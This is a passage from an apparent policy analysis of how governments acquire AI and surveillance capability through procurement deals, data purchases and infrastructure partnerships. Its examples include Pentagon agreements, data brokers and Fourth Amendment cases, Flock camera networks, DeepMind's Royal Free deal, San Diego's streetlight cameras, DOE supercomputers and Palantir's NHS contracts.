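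The argument about operational risk also applies to OpenAI. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, observes that OpenAI's control over its cloud and safety software may restrict the military more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, which makes it harder to explain its treatment of Anthropic by operational risk alone, though OpenAI had at least agreed in writing that the Pentagon could make any lawful use of its models. Tillipman considers the argument over suppliers' limits less important than the government's failure to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys commercial AI.

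### Did the Pentagon bypass Congress?

The Pentagon used a prototype agreement under a power that Congress had delegated to it and repeatedly expanded, so it did not have to stretch the meaning of an old law. In 2017 Congress raised the threshold for advance notice from $250 million to $500 million and told the department to prefer other transactions for science, technology and prototyping programs. In 2022 it added the definition that covers pilots of commercial technology. In 2024 it let lower-ranking officials approve agreements worth between $100 million and $500 million.

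Congress can also refuse to expand the authority to use these agreements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* proposed a new way to award production work directly after an other transaction. The final defense act for 2026 left out an expansion of the authority, according to War on the Rocks. Congress also votes on funding for these agreements every year, and it has repeatedly made it easier for the Pentagon to acquire AI through them, which counts against the claim that the Pentagon did so behind Congress's back.

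That answers the charge of evasion, but part of the objection still holds. Congress relaxed the rules on how the military buys prototypes and set conditions on prices, competition and the kinds of companies involved, but none on surveillance or the choice of targets. When Hegseth required "any lawful use", he used purchasing terms to make policy in an area where Congress had left a gap.

It is also harder for Congress to take back the power to use other transactions than it would have been to withhold it. A bill to restrict these agreements needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. President Trump has ordered officials to use the agreements more. Opponents in Congress could have a majority and still fail, like the Los Angeles council members who opposed the police pilot. But Congress passes a defense policy bill every year,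 and a president might not veto the whole bill to block limits attached to it.

Congress has started to use that bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the human judgment standard into law and explain what it requires. People would have to be able to supervise and shut down autonomous weapons, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and create a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text came largely from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

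The draft does less about domestic surveillance, the other half of the dispute, and is less specific on it than several rival Democratic proposals. A separate bipartisan bill from October would require large AI contractors to report more to the Pentagon, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). By then, more than seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had changed suppliers.

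The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress sets the office's funding, so it could refuse the cut in the same year it gives the office this new job.

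## How do data-sharing deals give the state new powers?

Surveillance needs data as well as software, and private companies hold much of that data. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about how the military might use such data, including phone locations that it can buy without a court order. Agencies can also search data through a network that a company runs, as police do with Flock's license plate cameras, or give their own records to a company to build a product, as a London hospital trust did with Google DeepMind. None of these arrangements began with a legislative vote on who should get the data.

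### Buying what a warrant would have to compel

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. For decades, that protection did not cover most information held by companies. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, a rule known as the third-party doctrine (Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026)).

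*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone carriers without a warrant. The Court ruled that this was a search because the records showed nearly everywhere he had been and because people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

Agencies that buy location data read *Carpenter* as applying only when the government forces a company to hand over records. The carriers in that case had to obey a court order, whereas data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, sell it willingly. Anyone else could buy the same records, so on this view the government is just another customer and has not searched anyone. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover brokers that get their data from phone apps. *Why US agencies buy personal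 info and what it means* (McKenna, 2023) described the law as "largely silent" on such purchases.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court weakened part of the agencies' argument in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 meters of the building. Google identified three users, including the robber, Chatrie. The government argued that no search had occurred, since Chatrie had chosen to let Google record his location and police had looked at only a short period. The Court rejected both points, noting that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn on location recording and that even a brief record can reveal someone's religion, politics or relationships.

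*Chatrie* does not settle whether buying data is a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, quoted by CyberScoop, held that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information" from a technology company. An agency could argue that it demands nothing from a broker, but the Court's reasons concerned how much location data reveals, which is the same when the government pays for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch instead treated the records as Chatrie's property. A broker's right to sell such records might then depend on whether the phone's owner had really agreed to the sale.

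| Where an agency gets location records | What it needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A phone carrier | Usually a warrant, since *Carpenter* | A judge |
| Google | Usually a warrant, since *Chatrie* | A judge |
| A data broker | A contract and money | The broker or the agency's own officials |

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is one of the buyers of Americans' data, including location histories. Its director, Kash Patel, confirmed the purchases to Congress on March 18, 2026, as McKenna recounts in Salon's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. McKenna considers them a way around the Constitution. People have little choice but to accept long terms of service when they buy a device or use an app, and companies treat that acceptance as consent to sell their data.

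### What does AI add?

Brokers often sell location records under a device number instead of a name, but an analyst can usually identify a phone's owner from the house where it is kept at night and the office where it is kept on weekdays. Software has been able to make such links for years. Newer AI models can also read posts, documents and other unstructured text, combine them with the location records and answer questions in plain English.

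In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque. It could do so from the person's visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its social media posts and phone location during services. Each record reveals little by itself, and an agency could make the inference without first having a reason to suspect the person.

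Guariglia argues that the amount of work it took to follow even one person used to protect people from surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to go through one person's records for a month. Checking 10,000 people would take about five years of full-time work, so an agency would need a very good reason to do it. If software can do it overnight, the agency can go ahead without one. If the software wrongly flags one person in a hundred, it will produce 100 false leads. Guariglia expects busy officials to approve many of the software's conclusions without checking them.

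This is mostly a warning about what agencies could do. Guariglia points to China and to American police centers that merge many data feeds, but gives no documented case of a federal agency running bought data through a language model in this way. Agencies have shown signs of interest, though. Guariglia says the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has created a marketplace that makes it easier for intelligence agencies to buy personal data, and McKenna reports that the Department of Homeland Security has spent millions on AI software that detects emotion in people's online posts.

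### The agencies' defense

Agencies say the purchases are lawful and useful. They argue that if companies can buy location data to learn who visits a shopping mall, and foreign intelligence services can buy it too, the FBI should also be able to. They add that buying data forces nobody to hand it over and can be quicker than getting a court order when investigators are looking for a missing person.

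An advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence accepted much of this in a report that the director's office released in 2023. The panel found that commercially available information had clear intelligence value. But it warned that the data covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a particular person for a particular reason.

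The comparison with private buyers is weaker than it looks, because companies cannot arrest people. The argument that the data is useful is harder to judge, because agencies keep most of their successes secret. Even a list of those successes would not show how often investigators could have obtained a warrant for the same records. In the Chatrie case, the police got a warrant from a magistrate and still found their suspect.

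Congress could decide whether federal agencies may buy this data. It funds the agencies every year and can question their directors, as it did Patel. But the money for data is usually part of a large appropriation, so members can vote for it without knowing that they are paying for location histories.

### One town's cameras, thousands of agencies' searches

Flock Safety's network gives agencies access to license plate data that other agencies have collected. A police department pays for its own cameras, and Flock stores the readings on its servers. If the department joins Flock's national search, it can look up plates on other members' cameras, and they can look up plates on the department's cameras. The cameras also compare every passing plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*).

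A town that installs 20 cameras to find stolen cars can become part of a national tracking system. Federal immigration agents benefited from such a system without building it. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that search logs from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police around the country had run for federal agencies or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement.

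In their report on Flock's federal pilot, University of Washington researchers described three ways federal agents got data from local police. Some police departments in Washington State had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol. Others had not agreed to share it, but the Border Patrol appeared to have access anyway. In a third group, local officers ran searches on behalf of federal agents. A department can close off the direct route by refusing to share with the federal government, but federal agents can still get its data if any other member of the network runs searches for them.

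The size of the problem is hard to measure. Have I Been Flocked?, a campaign site that collects search logs through public-records requests, had gathered about 243 million searches covering 4.7 million plates by September 2026, but that total includes searches for every purpose, from murders to stolen cars. A single national search leaves an entry in the log of each department it reaches, so the more than 7,000 immigration searches that Dayton found were probably not all aimed at drivers there. Adding up several cities' figures would count some searches many times. Counts based on the logs also miss immigration searches for which officers entered a vaguer reason.

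Flock has changed its system several times since these reports. In August 2025, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused them. The company also began filtering out immigration searches in some states whose laws forbid them. On August 13, 2026, it announced more auditing and accountability controls for police (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*).

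Better audits help a department supervise its own officers, but they help much less with officers from other agencies. Bluffton, a town in South Carolina, has civilian auditors, software that looks for unusual searches and a public website about its cameras. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that none of these measures covers the roughly 4,000 outside agencies that can search the town's data. DeFlock The USA campaigns against Flock, but its point holds because a town cannot question or discipline another state's police.

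City councils could have decided whether to share the data, and some had a partial chance to do so, because a council that votes on a camera contract can attach conditions. But if the contract papers describe the cameras as a local crime-fighting tool, members may not think to ask about the national search, which the police can join later without returning to the council. Dayton's officials covered their cameras only after the searches had taken place. State legislatures can set limits for all their cities at once, as California's did, but they have little power over an officer in another state who receives the data and passes it on.

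### The Royal Free's patient records

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust is a public body that runs several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In September 2015 it signed an agreement with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to develop a phone app called Streams using the trust's data and DeepMind's technology. The app would alert doctors when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill patients if missed.

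The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records, some several years old, on about 1.6 million patients. Most of these patients had no kidney injury. In April 2016, the public learned how much data was involved when the magazine New Scientist obtained the agreement. It reported that the records could reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions.

The trust argued that it had shared the records for "direct care", a principle that lets a hospital assume patients agree to let the people treating them see their records. But in the first months DeepMind was using the data to test the app, and no doctor was yet relying on the app to treat anyone. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, and the regulator was not persuaded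 that a test needed 1.6 million records.

The regulator required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit, but did not fine it or make it stop using Streams. The finding was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, and not against DeepMind.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone affected. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To sue for the whole group, Prismall had to show that every member had a viable claim, even patients whose records contained almost nothing sensitive, and the judges concluded that he could not. Their reasoning makes it hard for a large group of patients to sue together over such a deal, though they did not rule that the transfer was lawful.

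Streams is a good example of how a public body can provide data in place of money. The trust paid little or nothing for the app, so the deal raised no large question about spending, and the data, the trust's most valuable contribution, did not appear as a cost. Streams is an imperfect example of AI, however, because the version doctors used applied a standard health service formula instead of machine learning.

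Parliament could have required approval for transfers on this scale, but no rule obliged the trust to ask Parliament or a minister, so the lack of a vote was a gap in the sense used earlier. The trust did breach privacy law, which Parliament had passed in 1998 and which the regulator enforced almost two years after the agreement. A member of Parliament would have needed to know about the agreement to object in time.

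### Michaels on informal partnerships

Jon Michaels, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, described a similar problem in American intelligence work in *All the President's Spies* (2008). He argued that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, intelligence agencies came to depend on companies for information and often preferred to get it through informal deals. For example, telephone companies gave customers' call records to the National Security Agency, and FedEx and Western Union helped the government watch parcels and money transfers.

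The argument is that oversight depends on how an agency gets data. If it asks a court for an order, a judge reviews the request. If it runs a formal program under a surveillance statute, it may have to report to congressional committees. An informal agreement with a company's executives can avoid both kinds of oversight. The company may cooperate out of patriotism, or because it wants contracts or the goodwill of its regulators, and its customers are unlikely to find out. Michaels wanted the government to put such agreements in writing and disclose them to overseers, and he wanted companies to share responsibility for making sure that happened.

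Michaels could study only the partnerships that had become public, often through leaks, so the article cannot show how common they were. Among later cases, its account closely fits Project NOLA's alerts in New Orleans, which reached officers without a contract. It fits purchases from data brokers less well. The agency still avoids going to a judge, but the purchase leaves an invoice and a contract that an inspector general or a congressional committee can request to find out what the agency bought.

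Congress eventually responded to the telephone companies' cooperation, largely by authorizing part of it. In 2008 it protected the companies from lawsuits and passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. In doing so, agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. The debate over renewing Section 702 has become the main opportunity to restrict government data purchases.

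### Where Congress stands

The House passed the proposed ban, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Members of Congress have since put it into larger surveillance bills, including a House bill introduced and sent to committee on March 5, 2026 (BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026)).

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, contains the most detailed recent proposed ban on these deals. It would forbid federal law enforcement agencies to obtain personal data about Americans, or people in the United States, from private organizations "in exchange for anything of value". The ban would cover supposedly anonymous data that someone could link to a person. Agencies could still buy some information that people had willingly made public, if the seller swore to its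 origin, but not location or biometric data. The bill also exempts whistleblower rewards, background checks with written consent, and larger datasets that include foreigners abroad and from which the agency cannot reasonably exclude Americans.

The bill would bar a federal agency from getting data from a local police department if the department had bought it in a way the agency itself could not. The agency would have to destroy any such data it received by mistake, and prosecutors could not use it as evidence. The ban might cover some license plate data from Flock's network, though Flock and its customers could argue that a town buys cameras rather than data and already owns what they record.

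The bill's definition covers payment in services and other favors as well as money, so an agency could not get around it by trading for the records. But the definition would not seem to cover a company that gave the records away and asked for nothing in return. This weakness is worth fixing because companies have often offered free technology to police and federal agencies.

In April 2026, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment to the Section 702 renewal to ban the whole federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. He argued that agencies were buying data to avoid the warrants *Carpenter* requires (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, 2026). The Daily Signal reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a "clean extension" and said amendments would put its passage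 at risk. Party leaders largely control which amendments reach the House floor, so a proposal with many supporters may never get a vote.

The House then failed to pass even a short extension on June 11 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired the next day. Collection has continued because a court had already approved it for a year, until March 17, 2027. Supporters of renewal want to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress starts in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and more members of the new Congress are likely to want limits.

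Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill and to end the purchases. Six days later, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)).

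Opponents of Section 702 can win by blocking its renewal in Congress, but opponents of data purchases have to pass a law to stop them, because the government's power to buy data has no expiry date. If Congress does nothing by March, the government may have to stop some of its surveillance of foreigners abroad, while the FBI can go on buying Americans' location histories.

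## How do infrastructure partnerships bring in AI capability?

Governments can also acquire cameras and computers as part of a larger construction project. The invoice may then be for something else, such as street lighting, whereas a broker that sells location histories to the FBI invoices it for data. Alternatively, a company may pay much of the project's cost in exchange for land, electricity, data or computing time.

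San Diego's council approved thousands of cameras in 2016 as part of a contract for energy-saving streetlights. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced plans to host AI supercomputers that companies would help pay for and also use.

### San Diego's streetlights

On December 13, 2016, the council voted unanimously for a contract with GE Current, a General Electric subsidiary, to fit streetlights with LEDs. Fortune (2017) reported that the $30 million project would save the city $2.4 million a year, so it would pay for itself in about twelve and a half years, before interest. The contract also offered financing.

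Under the same contract, GE Current would put "sensor nodes" containing cameras and microphones on about 4,200 poles. Software turned the pictures into anonymous records, such as the size and speed of a passing vehicle. City planners wanted these records to help manage traffic and parking.

The San Diego council's papers mentioned the streetlight cameras' other uses, according to the City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020). The ordinance listed "public safety" after traffic control and parking, and a price schedule in the contract included a service for viewing photos and video from the lights. A careful reader could have inferred that the police might want the footage.

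But city staff did little to draw attention to it. Fortune reported that the council did not discuss privacy before the vote, and that the mayor's spokeswoman described the output as "anonymous data with no personal identifiers". Staff later presented the project to the council as an outdoor lighting program, according to La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*. Tech Policy Press recounts that the city's project director stressed to reporters that the cameras were not capturing video at the time.

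San Diego police first asked for footage in August 2018, after a killing downtown. They wrote rules for using it seven months later, and a fact sheet from the City of San Diego (2019) described their access that May. By the time a council committee discussed the subject in January 2020, police had requested footage in more than 200 investigations.

Police said the footage had helped them solve more than 100 crimes, though nobody can tell how many they would have solved without it. In one murder case, a camera tracked a disguised robber for ten blocks until he took off his mask. 79 of the first 246 requests concerned traffic incidents, and the video sometimes showed that a driver had lied about who ran a red light.

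The police were using ordinary video without AI. The cameras could not read license plates or recognize faces, and police rules banned adding either ability. But the police had written that ban themselves and could lift it, and the same rules let them consider connecting the lights to other video analysis systems. Once a city has installed thousands of cameras, adding software is a much smaller step than building the network.

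### What the contract allowed and what it cost to undo

The city owned the video and the anonymous records. GE Current owned the analysis it derived from those records, so the city was giving the company data as well as money. Tech Policy Press writes that officials did not highlight the company's opportunities to mine the data. GE Current told the city it had not sold any of its analysis.

The contract also let the city buy as many additional nodes as it wanted. By January 2020, staff had chosen locations for another 1,000.

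In November 2019 a lawyer, Cory Briggs, told the council that the city could stop storing video only by paying to get out of the contract. The city attorney replied that the city could, at no cost, either set the storage time to zero, as Portland, Oregon, had done with the same equipment, or stop paying Genetec, the company that retrieved video for the police.

Either option would have ended police access at little cost but left the cameras on the poles, so a later official could have turned storage back on. The city attorney's reply did not include the cost of removing the nodes, which is the more important figure for a council that wants to reverse its decision permanently.

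San Diego's case resembles the Seattle drone case because the council approved the purchase without understanding one of its main uses. It is closer to delegation than evasion, since the ordinance approving the purchase mentioned public safety. In 2018 the police began using the footage without going back to the council. San Diego later passed an ordinance on surveillance technology.

### Who pays for the new supercomputers?

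The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest computers. In one week of October 2025, it announced nine new supercomputers for the labs (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). Its partners were the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the cloud company Oracle and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

| Machine | Laboratory and companies | Funding | Timing |
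|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD, HPE and Oracle | The department and companies both invest and share the computing | Online by November 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | The same model as Lux | No date given at the announcement |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, with AMD and HPE | Competitive purchase, possibly through a lease | Delivery in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos, with Nvidia and HPE | Future appropriations, if Congress provides them | Operation in 2027 |

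Lux was the first machine under what the US Department of Energy called a new partnership model. In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), an official said the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

The Department of Energy was buying Discovery through its traditional process, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), although the official seemed to be describing both Lux and Discovery. The department's later actions support the 2025 announcement. In January 2026, it asked banks and leasing companies how it could pay for Discovery over time and end up owning it, according to its *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026).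 The department would probably not need a lender if AMD and HPE were paying for the machine.

Nobody has published how much each side is paying for Lux. AMD (2025) put Lux and Discovery together at $1 billion of "private and public funding", and the laboratories' spokespeople would not give Zhang a breakdown. The department also did not specify in its announcement who owns Lux. The companies may own it because they supplied it, or the department may own a share because it also invested.

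The division of computing time is equally unclear. NVIDIA wrote that Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies will run their own work on it. This may soon happen on Lux. Arena Physica, a private company, announced in November 2026 that it would train its next model there with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The model predicts electromagnetic fields for designers of chips and communications equipment. Arena did not disclose how much computing time it would get or whether it would pay.

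The department's announcement mentions a competition for Discovery but not for Lux. Without rival offers to compare, outsiders cannot tell whether another company would have put in more money or asked for less computing time.

### What did Congress know?

Six weeks after the announcement, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, testified before the House Science Committee. His written statement, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), cited Discovery and Solstice as examples of a new kind of collaboration. It gave no costs, ownership terms or division of computing time for either machine, and did not mention Lux.

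At the hearing, Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a few companies, and Gil agreed, according to MeriTalk. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to holding the hearing before Energy Secretary Chris Wright had testified (Lofgren (2025), in *The Genesis Mission*).

The hearing was about the Genesis Mission, a program President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order that created it committed no money. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, traced some of its early funding to a July 2025 budget law. That law gave the department $150 million for scientific AI models, mainly to prepare data, and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million to use AI. Congress had therefore voted to fund AI research at the department, but those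 votes did not settle what the department could offer companies in exchange for a supercomputer.

Congress has since used its control of the budget more directly. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked to move $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology. The House spending bill did not fund the new office and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the administration requested, according to the House Science Committee.

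A House Appropriations Committee summary still listed Genesis among the programs that would get more support within the Office of Science's $8.525 billion. It gave no separate figure for the mission, which would leave the department room to decide how much to spend on it. In November 2026, Gil disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A separate budget line would make that dispute easier to settle.

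### The companies' contributions to Genesis

Companies have also contributed to Genesis without building a machine. In December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, and two months later it set up a consortium for its partners. Three House members cited the agreements in a letter supporting the mission (Gooden, McCaul and Harrigan, 2026).

In October 2026, 11 companies promised the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic and Google also contributed. By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary on November 24, the total had reached $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis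 Mission* (2026).

That is more than nine times the $265 million in cash that Congress provided in the July 2025 budget law, but the two amounts are not directly comparable. A laboratory can spend cash with any supplier but can use a computing credit only with the company that issued it. Providing $1 of credit may also cost that company much less than $1.

The companies may gain from the mission too. The department required large research teams applying for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding to have a private-sector partner. Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 awards. Scientists who build their work on donated credits may also become paying customers when the credits run out, as federal agencies did after the $1 chatbot deals.

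The White House's science director told Congress in July 2026 that Genesis had "more than $5 billion in total commitments" across the government (House Science Committee, 2026). Legislators can learn little from that total unless they know how much of it is public money, how much is credit, and what the companies expect in return.

### Private data centers on federal land

The department has also offered companies land. In October 2025 it was seeking proposals for AI data centers at its national laboratories, Zhang reported. Unlike Lux, these projects could let a company lease a site, build a data center and run it mainly for its own customers. In return, the government might get rent, cheaper computing or priority access in an emergency.

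An agency may not need a new appropriation to lease out land it already controls. If the rent were low, the deal would look small in a budget even if the site were very valuable to the company renting it. Much of that value could come from an electricity grid connection, which a data center needs and which can take years to get elsewhere.

Utility customers may also bear part of the cost. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told Gil at the December hearing that households in Virginia were paying for data centers' energy infrastructure through their utility bills. If a data center on federal land also raised household bills, that cost would not appear in the federal budget.

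### Payment in kind

In an infrastructure partnership, private capital can replace part of an appropriation, while the government contributes things it already has. Los Angeles, for example, agreed to provide poles and electricity for Axon's free license plate readers. A national laboratory can provide a building, power, scientific data and access to its researchers. Accountants may record the electricity as an operating cost and the land as an existing asset, so neither appears in the budget as spending on AI.

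The main argument for these partnerships is speed. The department expected them to cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". It planned to have Lux running within six months, and later reported that this had taken less than a year. Discovery will not be ready for use until 2029. AI chips improve so quickly that a laboratory that waits three years for a machine may fall well behind private researchers.

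Some of that speed probably has little to do with who paid. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on a later generation. Discovery is also meant to be far more powerful than Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reported that Lux entered the November 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14. An ordinary purchase of existing chips might also have been quick if Congress had provided the money.

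The other argument is that the government cannot afford enough computing by itself. Gil testified that the private sector carries out nearly 70 percent of American research and development. Sharing a machine can also reduce waste, because a company can use it when government scientists do not need it. Getting half of a new supercomputer may be a good deal if the government would otherwise get none.

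Whether a partnership is a good deal depends on its terms. Suppose a company and a laboratory build a $500 million AI computer that will last five years. The company pays $300 million and the laboratory pays $200 million from its research budget. The laboratory also supplies 20 megawatts of electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $10.5 million a year, or $53 million over five years. The laboratory spends another $47 million on the building, cooling and staff.

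| | Company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | $300 million | $200 million |
| Electricity | | $53 million |
| Building, cooling and staff | | $47 million |
| Total | $300 million | $300 million |

Each side has paid half of the $600 million total, so an even split of the computing time would be fair. If the laboratory got only 30 percent, it would pay $300 million for computing that cost $180 million to provide. The public would then give the company a $120 million subsidy, although the company appeared to be the larger investor.

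### What would a legislature need to see?

A legislature could not do this calculation for Lux, because it would need to know what each side contributes, how they split the computing time, and who goes first when both want the machine. Half the computing time over five years is worth less to the government if the company gets most of the first two years, when the chips are newest. That share is worth more if the government keeps the machine afterwards.

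Data is harder to value than electricity, so legislators would need to see what the company is allowed to do with the data. Gil told the House committee that companies could not take away models trained on classified information and that the department would control access to a model as strictly as access to the data used to train it. That limit is useful, but a company could still gain a commercial advantage from unclassified results or from watching how the laboratory's scientists use its products.

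Infrastructure partnerships can also be difficult to leave. In April 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the energy and defense secretaries how much their departments depended on Nvidia. The company had just bought the developer of Slurm, the software that schedules work on many of the government's supercomputers. A laboratory that gets its chips, scheduling software and research credits from one company may find it hard to refuse that company's terms for the next machine.

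Companies may object that publishing prices and terms would help their competitors. A committee could examine the full agreement in private and publish only the totals, including the value of the land and electricity. If a lender quotes a price for leasing Discovery, Congress can roughly compare the cost of owning a whole supercomputer with what the department gave up for a share of Lux. The comparison would have to account for how much more powerful Discovery will be.

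## Does the same happen outside the United States?

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) and London's police both began using software from Palantir, the company behind New Orleans's crime forecasts, through small deals. The NHS started with a £1 offer during the Covid-19 pandemic and now has a contract that could reach £330 million. Parliament never voted on that contract. The police started with a pilot for just under £500,000 and planned to follow it with a £50 million contract, which the London mayor's office blocked in May 2026.

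### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir's Foundry software combines data that an organization keeps in separate systems. In March 2020, the company offered it to health officials for £1 to help them plan the pandemic response, including supplies of protective equipment, according to Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023).

That summer the government signed a contract for about £1 million. In the official notice, republished by Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts, the government called the contract a four-month "Trial Period" and promised "a full procurement" for long-term support. A second notice, in Tussell's *Provision of data management platform services* (2020), covers £908,000 of work from June 12 to September 30 and may describe part of the same deal. Officials published it on November 26, eight weeks after the work was due to end.

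In December 2020, without the full procurement, Palantir received a two-year, £23 million contract through G-Cloud, a government catalog of approved suppliers similar to the one US agencies use to order chatbots. Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) explains that buyers who use G-Cloud do not have to publish a tender. The public first heard of the contract from the website openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove, which took legal action the following year.

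NHS England, the body that runs the health service, opened a competition for a permanent system on January 10, 2023, almost three years after the £1 offer. It kept Palantir in place while the competition ran. An MP asked whether NHS England had considered other suppliers for that period. The health department answered that it had not, because keeping the existing supplier would support the competition, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

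NHS England then signed another contract to cover the move from Foundry to the winner's platform. In November 2023 it announced that a group of companies led by Palantir had won. The group's platform is also based on Foundry.

| Start | Deal | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Pandemic planning | £1 | Palantir made the offer |
| June 2020 | Trial period | About £1 million | Catalog order |
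| December 2020 | Two-year contract, later extended to June 2023 | £23 million before the extension | Catalog order; no other supplier considered for the extension |
| June 2023 | Transition to the new platform | £24.9 million | Order from a list of approved suppliers |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform | Up to £330 million over seven years | Open competition |

The £330 million is a forecast. The NHS pays for what it uses, so the bill depends on how many hospitals join and how much they use the platform, according to the notice in UK Spending's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024). Contracts Finder (2024), the government's notice site, lists the value of the first period, which runs to February 2027, as £182 million.

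NHS England's *Contract explainer* defends the 2023 competition as rigorous, saying that any eligible supplier could bid and that several assessors scored the bids against clear criteria. But by then Palantir had been running the NHS's pandemic data system for more than three years. It could point to working products and to staff who already knew the software, while a rival could only promise to build something as good. That probably helped Palantir, though nobody has shown that it decided the result.

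The NHS's terms on data are much stricter than the ones New Orleans accepted. Palantir may not sell NHS data, even in anonymous form, or use it to train an AI model, and may process it only as an NHS body instructs. DeepMind, by contrast, had tested its own app on the Royal Free's patient records.

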